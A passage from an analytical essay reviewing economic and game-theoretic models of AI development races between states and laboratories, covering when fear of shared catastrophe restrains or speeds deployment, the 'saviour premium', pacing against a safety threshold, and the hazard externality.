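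If the rival is certain to deploy, Tan is right that joint waiting is irrelevant. But Tan assumes this certainty rather than deriving it from his model. A state can build chips, train larger models and hire researchers as fast as possible while still intending to test the final system before using it. Evidence that both sides are accelerating therefore doesn't establish that either would deploy an AGI it expected to fail half the time.

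The economic work that Tan extends also allows for joint waiting. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, found that two firms can both adopt a technology late if the gain from moving first is small enough. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considered a harsher contest, in which two firms pursue a patent that only one can win. A firm that starts research first gains a lead but also gives its rival a reason to start sooner. Because each firm expects that response, both may wait longer than a firm with no competitor would.

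Tan can reply that her result depends on the second firm still having a chance after the first one moves. In his model, the first deployment ends the contest. The comparison with runners fits the start of an AI programme better than the final decision to deploy.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to Tan's problem because a disaster again ends both firms' profits. In its model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. While either continues, there is a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. If both stop, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built. When the risk is high compared with the profit from continuing, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does.

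A shared danger does restrain firms that immediately see what each other does, because each can influence what the other does next. Neither will develop the technology beyond a certain limit, at which each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and want to stop too. In one example, the limit is about 3.5 units of technology when the hazard rate starts at 0.2. It falls to about 1.7 when the starting rate is 0.4, and at 0.8 neither firm develops the technology any further.

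The restraint can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger keeps growing until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. These cases resemble Tan's default, so the disagreement is partly about whether a rival would see a state's restraint and respond to it.

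Tan accepts some of this when he discusses monitoring. If a state can verify that its rival is far from able to deploy, he expects it to ignore the preemption threshold and wait for the survival threshold, which depends on D. He thinks monitoring becomes dangerous near the end of the race, when a state that learns it is about to lose may rush to deploy an unsafe system. The cancellation effect is therefore strongest when both states are almost ready to deploy, and weaker in the years before.

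Timing matters even if the rival will certainly deploy and take the whole prize. Tan gives the leader and follower the same π, which assumes the rival would deploy at the same moment with the same amount of safety research. Suppose instead that A can deploy now, with π at 0.5, or let B deploy a year later, with π at 0.65. When D is 100, A can expect −30 from deploying and −35 from waiting, so it deploys. When D is 1,000, A can expect −480 from deploying and −350 from waiting, so it does better by letting B win. In this example, the harm deters A once D exceeds about 133. The ruin term cancels exactly only when the rival's system would be just as dangerous as the state's own.

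### When leading and following carry different losses

Tan also assumes that both states lose the same amount in a disaster, and he leaves unequal losses to future research. A difference between the two countries wouldn't by itself change his result. If the United States would lose 100 and China 60 no matter which of them deployed, each would lose the same amount whether it led or followed, so the loss would cancel out of both decisions. The result changes if a state loses more when its own system fails than when its rival's does.

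The following extension, which isn't in Tan's paper, allows for that. Let D1 be a state's loss if it deploys and its system fails, and D2 its loss if it follows and the rival's system fails. Setting the two payoffs equal now gives

V = (I + (1 − π)(D1 − D2)) / ((1 − 2S)π)

Only the difference between D1 and D2 deters a deployer whose rival is about to deploy. The table holds π at 0.5, S at 0 and I at 10.

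| Loss if the state's own system fails (D1) | Loss if the rival's system fails (D2) | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 960 | 60 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 |

If the deployer loses 100 and the bystander loses 60, the threshold rises from Tan's 20 to 60. A disaster in which the deployer loses 1,000 and the bystander 960 has the same effect as one in which the deployer loses 40 and the bystander nothing. If only the deployer is harmed, as in the third row, the threshold equals the survival threshold, and the rival's presence no longer leads a state to deploy at an expected loss.

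A worldwide pandemic comes close to the first row. If each state would install a grid controller only on its own network, a controller failure is closer to the third row, though trade would spread some of a blackout's cost to other states. The grid failure that Tan lists as a warning shot is therefore a poor example of a harm that cancels. A state that had just suffered one would have reason to raise its estimate of D1 much more than that of D2, and so to demand a more valuable system before deploying again.

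The distinction matters less if the rival is willing to wait. Not deploying then results in joint restraint, which has a payoff of zero, so all of D1 counts against deploying.

The difference can also be negative. A state might be able to shut down its own failing system but not one its rival controls. If it would lose 60 from its own failure and 100 from its rival's, the formula gives a preemption threshold of −20. It would then deploy a system worth nothing to it just to keep its rival from deploying one.

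## The case that fear of shared harm speeds the race

A state may fear its rival's AGI more than its own because it thinks the rival's is more likely to fail. When Tan adds this belief to his model, the shared harm no longer cancels out and instead gives the state a reason to deploy. The larger the harm, the less valuable an AGI has to be for the state to want to deploy it first.

### The saviour premium

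Let π_self be the state's estimate of the chance that its own AGI would be aligned, and π_rival its estimate for the rival's. If the winner takes the whole prize, the state's expected payoffs from leading and following are

L = π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I

F = −(1 − π_rival)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of leading:

L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the size of the disaster multiplied by how much less likely the state thinks a disaster becomes if it goes first. Setting the whole expression to zero gives a new preemption threshold:

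V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Suppose the state puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, with a deployment cost of 10 and a shared harm of 100. The premium is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which equals the deployment cost. The threshold therefore falls from 20 to 0, and the state would be indifferent between deploying an AGI with no economic value and letting its rival go first.

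| Shared harm (D) | Saviour premium | Threshold if both seem equally safe | Threshold if the state thinks itself safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | −180 |

In the last row, the state would deploy even if a working AGI made it somewhat worse off. So the actors who worry most about a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry, if they also think their rivals are less careful.

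Tan attributes this reasoning to three heads of AI companies, mostly paraphrasing them without citing particular statements. On his account, Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk founded xAI to correct what he saw as misalignment in OpenAI's and Google's systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has presented American-led AGI as the only protection against an authoritarian alternative.

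Musk's position fits the formula best because it compares the safety of the systems. The argument attributed to Amodei is a reason to be among the leaders, which doesn't require deploying first and is compatible with his 2026 call for the industry to slow down. Altman's argument is about who would control a working AGI, so it concerns the prize, V, and would apply even if both systems were equally safe.

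Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compares developing powerful AI to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger every racer. A cautious developer has to move fast enough that it isn't overpowered by someone else's AI, but slowly enough to avoid setting off a mine itself. Karnofsky thinks that, in theory, it should deploy when holding back is riskier than going ahead, but he warns that developers will be biased towards believing their own systems are safer. He also describes ways to reduce the danger without going first, such as demonstrating the risks to other developers, merging with them, or helping governments find and stop dangerous projects.

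### What the premium depends on

Two rivals can't both be right that they are the safer one. If A's chance of success is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, and both know it, B has a negative premium. B's threshold for deploying rises from 25 to 50, while A's falls to 0. Accurate beliefs therefore make it more likely that the safer state deploys first, which is better for both than the riskier state deploying first.

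The problem arises when each state puts its own system's chance of success at 0.5 and the other's at 0.4. Both thresholds then fall to zero, although at least one state is mistaken. If each system in fact has a 0.4 chance of success, both states are rushing to prevent an extra danger that doesn't exist. Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the most optimistic member of a group to act when the others would not.

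Sharing safety methods can remove the premium. If A gives B its methods and B uses them, both have a 0.5 chance of success and A's threshold returns to 20. A has a selfish reason to share them, because its expected loss if B deploys first falls from 60 to 50. But this works only if B uses the methods, and a state in a hurry may skip them. Sharing also makes B more willing to deploy, since its threshold falls from 50 to 20.

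A could ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. Each side keeps to the pact out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. When technological leadership is very valuable, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two sides.

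The saviour premium also assumes that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. If both would otherwise wait, deploying first adds a danger instead of replacing a worse one. In the earlier game, with an AGI worth 60 and a harm of 100, waiting was the better choice if the chance that the rival would also wait was above 25 percent. If the state thinks its own system is safer by 10 percentage points, that threshold rises to 33 percent.

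Raising the harm to 1,000 lowers that figure to 11 percent, compared with 2 percent for states that consider themselves equally safe. However large the harm, a state that thinks it is safer by this margin will wait only if it sees at least a 9 percent chance that its rival will wait too. Fear of disaster therefore speeds the race only if the state is nearly certain that its rival will go ahead.

### Enmity and the capable laggard

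Tan's state assumes that its rival will be reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines when a rival would have reason to be reckless.

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It then decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A version below the limit of a state's knowledge is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. If an attempt fails harmlessly, the race continues.

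Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if a rival wins, where e is between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call e "enmity". If e is 0.6, a rival's victory is 60 percent as bad for a state as a disaster.

A simplified calculation shows why a laggard might take risks. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, and the best version it can deploy has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Its expected gain from deploying is e times its chance of winning, and its expected loss from a disaster is 0.1 × (1 − e), because the disaster would replace a defeat it would have suffered anyway.

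| Enmity (e) | Laggard's chance of winning if it deploys | Expected gain | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.06 | 0.07 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.04 | Deploy |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 | Wait |

The laggard in the second row is the dangerous one because it hates to lose and has a real chance of winning by cutting corners. If it catches up with the leader, it can use equally powerful technology more safely, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In one of the paper's examples, catching up cuts the risk of an attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so the danger increases as the race becomes closer.

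Higher enmity never reduces the danger in this model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. But enmity (e) is the loss from defeat divided by the loss from disaster, so a worse disaster lowers it. If the loss is 60 from defeat and 100 from disaster, e is 0.6. If the loss from disaster is 200, e is only 0.3, and the greater fear of disaster makes the laggard in the second row wait.

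Fear of shared harm speeds up the leader in some cases. If the leader expects a reckless laggard to cause a disaster, it may deploy a riskier system itself to end the race first. Stafford and colleagues also consider a scenario in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The leader then lacks this motive, although the laggard may still cut corners. As with the saviour premium, the leader has no reason to rush if it can persuade the laggard to wait.

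Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1942, Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the bomb, realised that it might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were later found to be wrong, but some concern remained until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared a German bomb. That fear helps explain why the project began, but not why the test took place, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

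*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some experimental evidence about laggards. Its 338 participants, recruited online, played companies in two-player races. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

This evidence is weak. The researchers planned to test whether the level of risk or a player's attitude to risk affected these choices. They examined race position only after finding that neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor players' attitudes to risk had a significant effect. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Each player's risk-taking also endangered only that player, so the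 experiment provides little evidence about how people respond when a rival's recklessness threatens them.

The idea that enmity makes a race more dangerous is older. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) uses a simpler model, in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety to provide. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8 performs at 0.1 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.5, which performs at 0.2. Because the winner's safety level is 0.5, its AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

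In this model, the danger rises with enmity and with the number of teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can overtake by giving up a little safety.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change two of these assumptions. They let luck affect who wins, and they let both the winner's and the loser's precautions affect the danger. Public knowledge of capabilities then usually makes the race safer, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less. It makes the race more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. The danger also grows with the loser's influence on safety. Stafford and colleagues add time, so that a state can wait for safer technology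 or catch up. Enmity and danger are still linked after these changes.

### When safer technology raises the total risk

Making a technology safer can also make a race more dangerous. In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and one state has a lead. Any version weaker than the most powerful one available to a state always has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. When the most powerful version has a risk above about 20 percent, both states can avoid using it. They deploy nothing while one is ahead, and use a weaker version if the other catches up.

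If safety research cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 21 percent to 16 percent, both states start deploying it at every stage of the race. Each attempt is safer than the same attempt was before the research, but about three times as dangerous as the attempts the states were previously willing to make. Economists call this response risk compensation.

Safety research raises the total risk only if states currently avoid the most dangerous version, and if the improvement is large enough to tempt them to use it but too small to offset their extra recklessness. Once they use that version at every stage, further safety research reduces the total risk. When enmity is higher, states are more likely to be using it already, so safety research is more likely to help.

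Stafford and colleagues applied this argument to autonomous weapons in 2022. They wrote that major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and that partial safety improvements might persuade governments to use them while serious risks remained. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until the results would make a powerful weapon much safer, or work on the safety of a less powerful alternative.

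In risk compensation, states hold back while the danger is high and become reckless when it falls. Fear was restraining them, so risk compensation is poor support for the claim that fear speeds the race.

### Whether the prospect of doom makes people impatient

Fear could also weaken restraint by making people care less about the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes this argument using an economic model without rivals. People value future benefits less than present ones partly because they may not live to enjoy them. If humanity has a probability M of going extinct each year, a benefit due in t years is worth (1 − M)^t times as much as the same benefit today. A benefit of 100 due in 30 years is worth about 97 now if M is 0.1 percent, 55 if it is 2 percent, and 21 if it is 5 percent.

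A purely selfish person responds to the risk of extinction as they would to the risk of their own death. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can disregard their own mortality if each generation replaces the last, because their children will enjoy the benefit instead. But extinction would leave no descendants to benefit. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for long-term projects, including those meant to prevent extinction.

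They allow one exception, for a project that people believe will itself lower the risk, and it matters a great deal in an AI race. The more dangerous a deployment looks, the more valuable it is to stop it. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 after allowing for every other danger. Cancelling a deployment with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction is then worth 1, while cancelling one with a 10 percent chance is worth 10.

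The paradox is stronger when the danger is permanent and a project removes only part of it. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and cutting the risk by a fifth adds 25 years. If the risk is 5 percent, humanity can expect to last only 20 years, and cutting it by a fifth adds just 5. A developer that thinks other people's AI systems, engineered pathogens or nuclear war will probably bring ruin soon therefore has less future to lose through its own recklessness, while profits due this year keep nearly all their value.

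The argument is theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner offer no evidence that people who learn about extinction risk become less careful. They write that political leaders currently behave as if the risk were close to zero. If so, impatience caused by fear of extinction can't explain why governments do so little to prevent it now. That impatience would become a problem only once governments took the danger seriously.

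Growiec and Prettner suggest that people would then need convincing that a specific measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities, would work. A developer that expects its rivals to continue regardless would be hard to convince that its own pause would lower the risk.

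## Whether one racer's restraint lowers the danger

A developer that expects its rivals to continue regardless may be right that pausing would achieve little. If the risk it adds, p in the inequality p × H > q × V, is zero, no loss is large enough to deter it, even one it would bear alone.

If disaster comes from the most advanced system, the leading developer lowers the danger directly by slowing down, though only until a rival overtakes it. A developer in second place has no direct effect on the danger by slowing down, but it may lower it indirectly if the leader notices and slows down too.

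### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh allow for both effects in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than full speed. They determine the safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle without danger.

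There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate, λ, that may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The follower's system adds nothing to the danger. If the leader pauses, its existing system stays dangerous until safety catches up.

Until a disaster occurs, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The values of r, α − β and g below give simple results and are not estimates.

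| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r | The rate at which firms discount future profit | 0.15 a year |
| α | How fast a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit | 0.2 a year |
| β | How fast a rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit | 0.1 a year |
| g | The speed of the safety threshold | 0.5 |

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold and each earns 1 a year. If both advance at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they stay at the threshold and run no risk. Their profits grow at g(α − β), or 5 percent a year. An income of 1 that grows at 5 percent and is discounted at 15 percent is worth

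1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

If both race, their profits grow at α − β, or 10 percent a year, but they face the hazard from then on. A constant hazard works like extra discounting, so racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + λ)

Racing would be worth 20 if it carried no danger. At a hazard of 0.05 it is worth 10, the same as pacing, and at any higher hazard both firms would be better off pacing.

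### When racing and pacing are stable

Neither firm can choose the joint outcome alone, so this comparison doesn't determine what they will do. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs, which they apply to an "effective hazard" when the danger grows with distance from the threshold. The effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the growing danger.

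| Effective hazard | What is stable | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.05 |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 0.10 |

Under a constant hazard, the break-even point of 0.05 is therefore the lower cutoff, where pacing becomes possible. Between 0.05 and 0.10, two firms can still race although both would prefer to pace.

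The lower cutoff exists because a firm that races alone always does at least as well as it would in a joint race. It sets the frontier itself, so the danger is the same, and a slower rival only increases its profit. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, no promise to pace will hold.

The upper cutoff depends on what a firm gains by slowing down alone. Dropping from full speed to half speed lowers its annual profit growth by (1 − g)α, or 10 percentage points. If its rival also slows down, the firm regains (1 − g)β, or 5 points, because it faces weaker competition, so its net loss is 5 points. A hazard of 8 percent a year is therefore enough to justify a joint slowdown but not a lone one. Above 10 percent, a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so racing is no longer stable.

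| Hazard rate | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | 18% | Only racing |
| 0.04 | 11.1 | 10 | 33% | Only racing |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 10 | 55% | Both |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 10 | 70% | Only pacing |

In the second row, firms race despite a one-in-three chance of losing everything within ten years. Each firm would rather have all of them race than all of them pace themselves, so this isn't a coordination failure. A larger harm to the firms themselves could change that, but in this model a firm can't lose more than its future profits.

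These cutoffs assume that firms respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that remember past behaviour and threaten to race forever if either stops pacing. Permanent pacing is then stable if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and, as before, each firm values permanent pacing at least as much as racing.

### What a lone slowdown achieves

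If two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other can't lower the danger by slowing down, because the racing firm still sets the frontier. A leader that slows down can reduce it, but only until the follower catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader has just reached the threshold and is 0.1 units of capability ahead. The hazard lies between the two cutoffs, and the threshold moves at half speed. If the leader paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then pace, the danger never appears. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety, and its expected payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. So the leader slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same once they are level.

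Restraint also becomes harder to justify the longer firms delay it. Suppose two level firms are already above the threshold when they consider a pause. In the running example with a hazard of 0.08, pausing is better for them than racing only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. With a hazard of 0.12, the limit is about 3.9 years. If safety will take longer than that, both keep racing, although they could have paced had they begun at the threshold.

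In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a bleaker case, in which a system stays dangerous forever. A firm then weighs the profit from further development against the increase in a danger it will face anyway. Suppose that, at the margin, another unit of capability adds 20 percent to profit and 5 percentage points to the yearly hazard, and the firm discounts the future at 10 percent. If the hazard is already 5 percent, the added danger costs the firm about 33 percent of its remaining value, so it stops. If the hazard is already 30 percent, the same addition costs only 12.5 percent, so it continues. Greater danger makes these firms more reckless because they have less left to lose. Growiec and Prettner's argument about impatience follows the same logic, but here each firm's own choice still affects the risk.

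Faster progress on safety favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.10 to 0.04, because firms give up less speed by staying safe. Stafford and colleagues describe a less encouraging effect, risk compensation, in which safer technology can tempt states to use it too soon. However, if the hazard rises steadily from zero instead of jumping at the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

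### Hidden capabilities

A firm can respond to a rival only after it sees what the rival has done. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag before release. During the lag, a new model earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the other firm.

A firm that secretly exceeds the pace can build a lead before its rival reacts. If the rival takes two years to react and the threshold moves at half speed, the lead is one unit of capability. The rival then starts racing too but can't close the gap, and the firm that cheated keeps the extra profit until a disaster happens. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

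Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. At or above the upper cutoff, it can be stable at any lag. Between the cutoffs, the longest lag at which it is stable depends heavily on the hazard.

| Hazard rate in the example | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.055 | 1.0 years |
| 0.06 | 2.1 years |
| 0.08 | 8.2 years |
| 0.10 | No limit |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger only just justifies pacing. A firm could benefit from binding itself to reveal its internal progress, since its rival would then have less reason to fear a hidden lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working within the company, such as the research organisation METR, could serve this purpose.

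More openness doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, each firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. A firm that can quickly learn of its rival's decision loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

In one example, racing brings disaster after a year on average, and each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the firms can still stop together, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race until disaster is certain. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can risk stopping first, and restraint becomes possible again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore prevent cooperation that was possible when news arrived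 more slowly.

### An unknown threshold and the most reckless player

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that nobody knows where the safety threshold is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past the threshold it destroys everyone. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, which a more powerful technology is more likely to win.

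A player with tighter restrictions than someone else is giving up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It does better by loosening them until it matches the least restrained player. In any stable outcome, all players therefore choose the same level. (Polborn sets aside outcomes in which players choose at random.)

Maximum recklessness is always stable, because no developer can reduce the danger alone. A safer level is stable only if no developer would gain by being more reckless. The developer that values the prize most relative to its loss from catastrophe is the most tempted, so its preferences determine which levels are stable. If the prize is worth 1 percent of the loss from catastrophe to nine developers and 10 percent to a tenth, the stable levels are the same as if it were worth 10 percent to all ten. The tenth developer may therefore still determine the danger even if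 the prospect of catastrophe is enough to restrain the other nine.

Polborn illustrates these attitudes with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton first heard that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. In Polborn's model, the prize is worth nothing to someone who holds that view. Compton later agreed to continue if the chance was below about three in a million.

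Increasing the number of players reduces recklessness in this model, provided that no player values the prize more than it fears catastrophe. With more rivals, a small increase in power is less likely to win the prize, while a player who dies loses just as much however many others die too. The table gives the chance of catastrophe at the safest stable level when, for every player, the prize is worth 10 percent of the loss and the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. A player whose technology is 10 percent more powerful than its only rival's wins 57 percent of the time in the middle column and 95 percent of the time in the last column.

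| Number of players | Power matters moderately | Power is nearly decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

These figures come from Polborn's full condition for stability. His example uses a simpler formula that rules out only small increases in recklessness, and it gives lower risks for ten players, 2.6 and 21 percent. At those levels, a player could gain by greatly loosening its restrictions all at once, so they are stable only if something prevents such a large change. In this example, risk still falls as players are added, but by less than the simpler formula implies, especially when power is nearly decisive. This decline also assumes that the newcomers are no more reckless than the most reckless player already in the race.

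Polborn's later work with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda suggests the opposite. In their model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. In the 2025 model, by contrast, precautions use no resources and only reduce a player's competitive strength. Whether a crowded industry is safer therefore depends on whether safety takes money and staff away from development, which it clearly does to some extent at AI companies.

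In the later model, one firm also has more influence over the others. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, the researchers find that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. This directly supports the view that one racer's restraint lowers the danger, but the commitment has to be credible, because rivals would have no reason to follow a company that could quietly speed up again.

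### Why the models disagree

The models differ in what a racer can do and what its rivals can see. In the table, a rival's move is "fixed" if the modeller assumes the rival will go ahead whatever the racer does.

| Model | Can a racer change its choice later? | Can rivals see each other's choices? | Whose system sets the risk? | Is the rival's move fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No, it chooses one pace | No | Any racer's, and a second racer adds nothing | No |
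| Roussel and colleagues | No, it races or pauses | No | The winner's | No |
| Tan | No, deployment is final | Not in the main model | The first deployer's, whichever state that is | Yes |
| Polborn | No, it sets its restrictions once | No | The least restricted | No |
| *Racing to Ruin* | No, stopping is final | Yes, at once or after a delay | The leader's | No |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes, it can change speed at any time | Yes, at once or after a lag | The leader's, compared with current safety | No |

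Tan's cancellation effect depends mainly on the last two columns, because it occurs only if a rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. Polborn notes that if his players moved one after another rather than simultaneously, only the safest stable level would remain, so seeing a rival's choice can matter even when nobody can reverse a decision.

An adjustable speed fits firms well because they release one model after another and can delay a product or resume work on it. A state can also adjust its AI programme while building it up, but using a decisive system against an enemy could be a single irreversible act, as Tan assumes. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

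Firms can see each other's released products but not their internal models, which is close to the set-up with a lag. States can observe large data centres from outside, but they have more reason and more means than firms to hide what runs inside them. If that makes their lags longer, pacing will be harder for states to sustain than for firms facing the same hazard. States have the advantage of fewer rivals to watch, but with two main contenders they are also in the case that Polborn finds most dangerous.

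The assumption that only the leader's system matters suits a loss of control over the world's most capable AI, but it fits survivable harms poorly, whether the deployer is a firm or a state. A second company's faulty grid controller can cause a separate blackout, and a second biology model without safeguards gives a malicious user another chance to find help. In such cases a follower's restraint directly lowers the danger, though it may not make the whole race safer by as much. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that when both firms' systems add to the risk, a firm that stops makes it less dangerous for its rival to continue, so the rival may race for longer.

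The assumption that a rival will not respond to restraint is most plausible when a secret programme is close to completion, and less plausible for firms whose leaders openly say they would respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit the range in which both racing and pacing are stable, though public statements are easy to make and neither company had to act on them.

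Even when restraint lowers the danger, a deployer has a selfish reason to hold back only if it would bear enough of the damage itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, therefore separates the harm a racing laboratory imposes on others from the competitive incentive to race.

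## How much of the damage falls on the deployer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a race among AI laboratories in which a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future value of them all. Even then, each laboratory ignores the losses its rivals would bear. Suppose three laboratories are worth 100 each, and one raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point by speeding up. The expected loss is 3, but that laboratory bears only 1 and its rivals bear the other 2. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls this neglect of rivals' losses the hazard externality.

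The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win it. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. One laboratory wins the prize however fast they all move, so any increase in one laboratory's chance of winning reduces its rivals' combined chance by the same amount.

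### How the two forces combine

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, but it also keeps each dangerous system in use for longer.

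With three laboratories, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75 percent of a laboratory's expected value, with 0.25 points coming from earlier profits and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. Because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger, it accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least three times that amount, about 8.3 percent. (Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, which is not quite the same as the probability of catastrophe.) Under a common rule that set one pace for all three, everybody's losses would count and speed would no longer improve a laboratory's odds of winning, so the same month of delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

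| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

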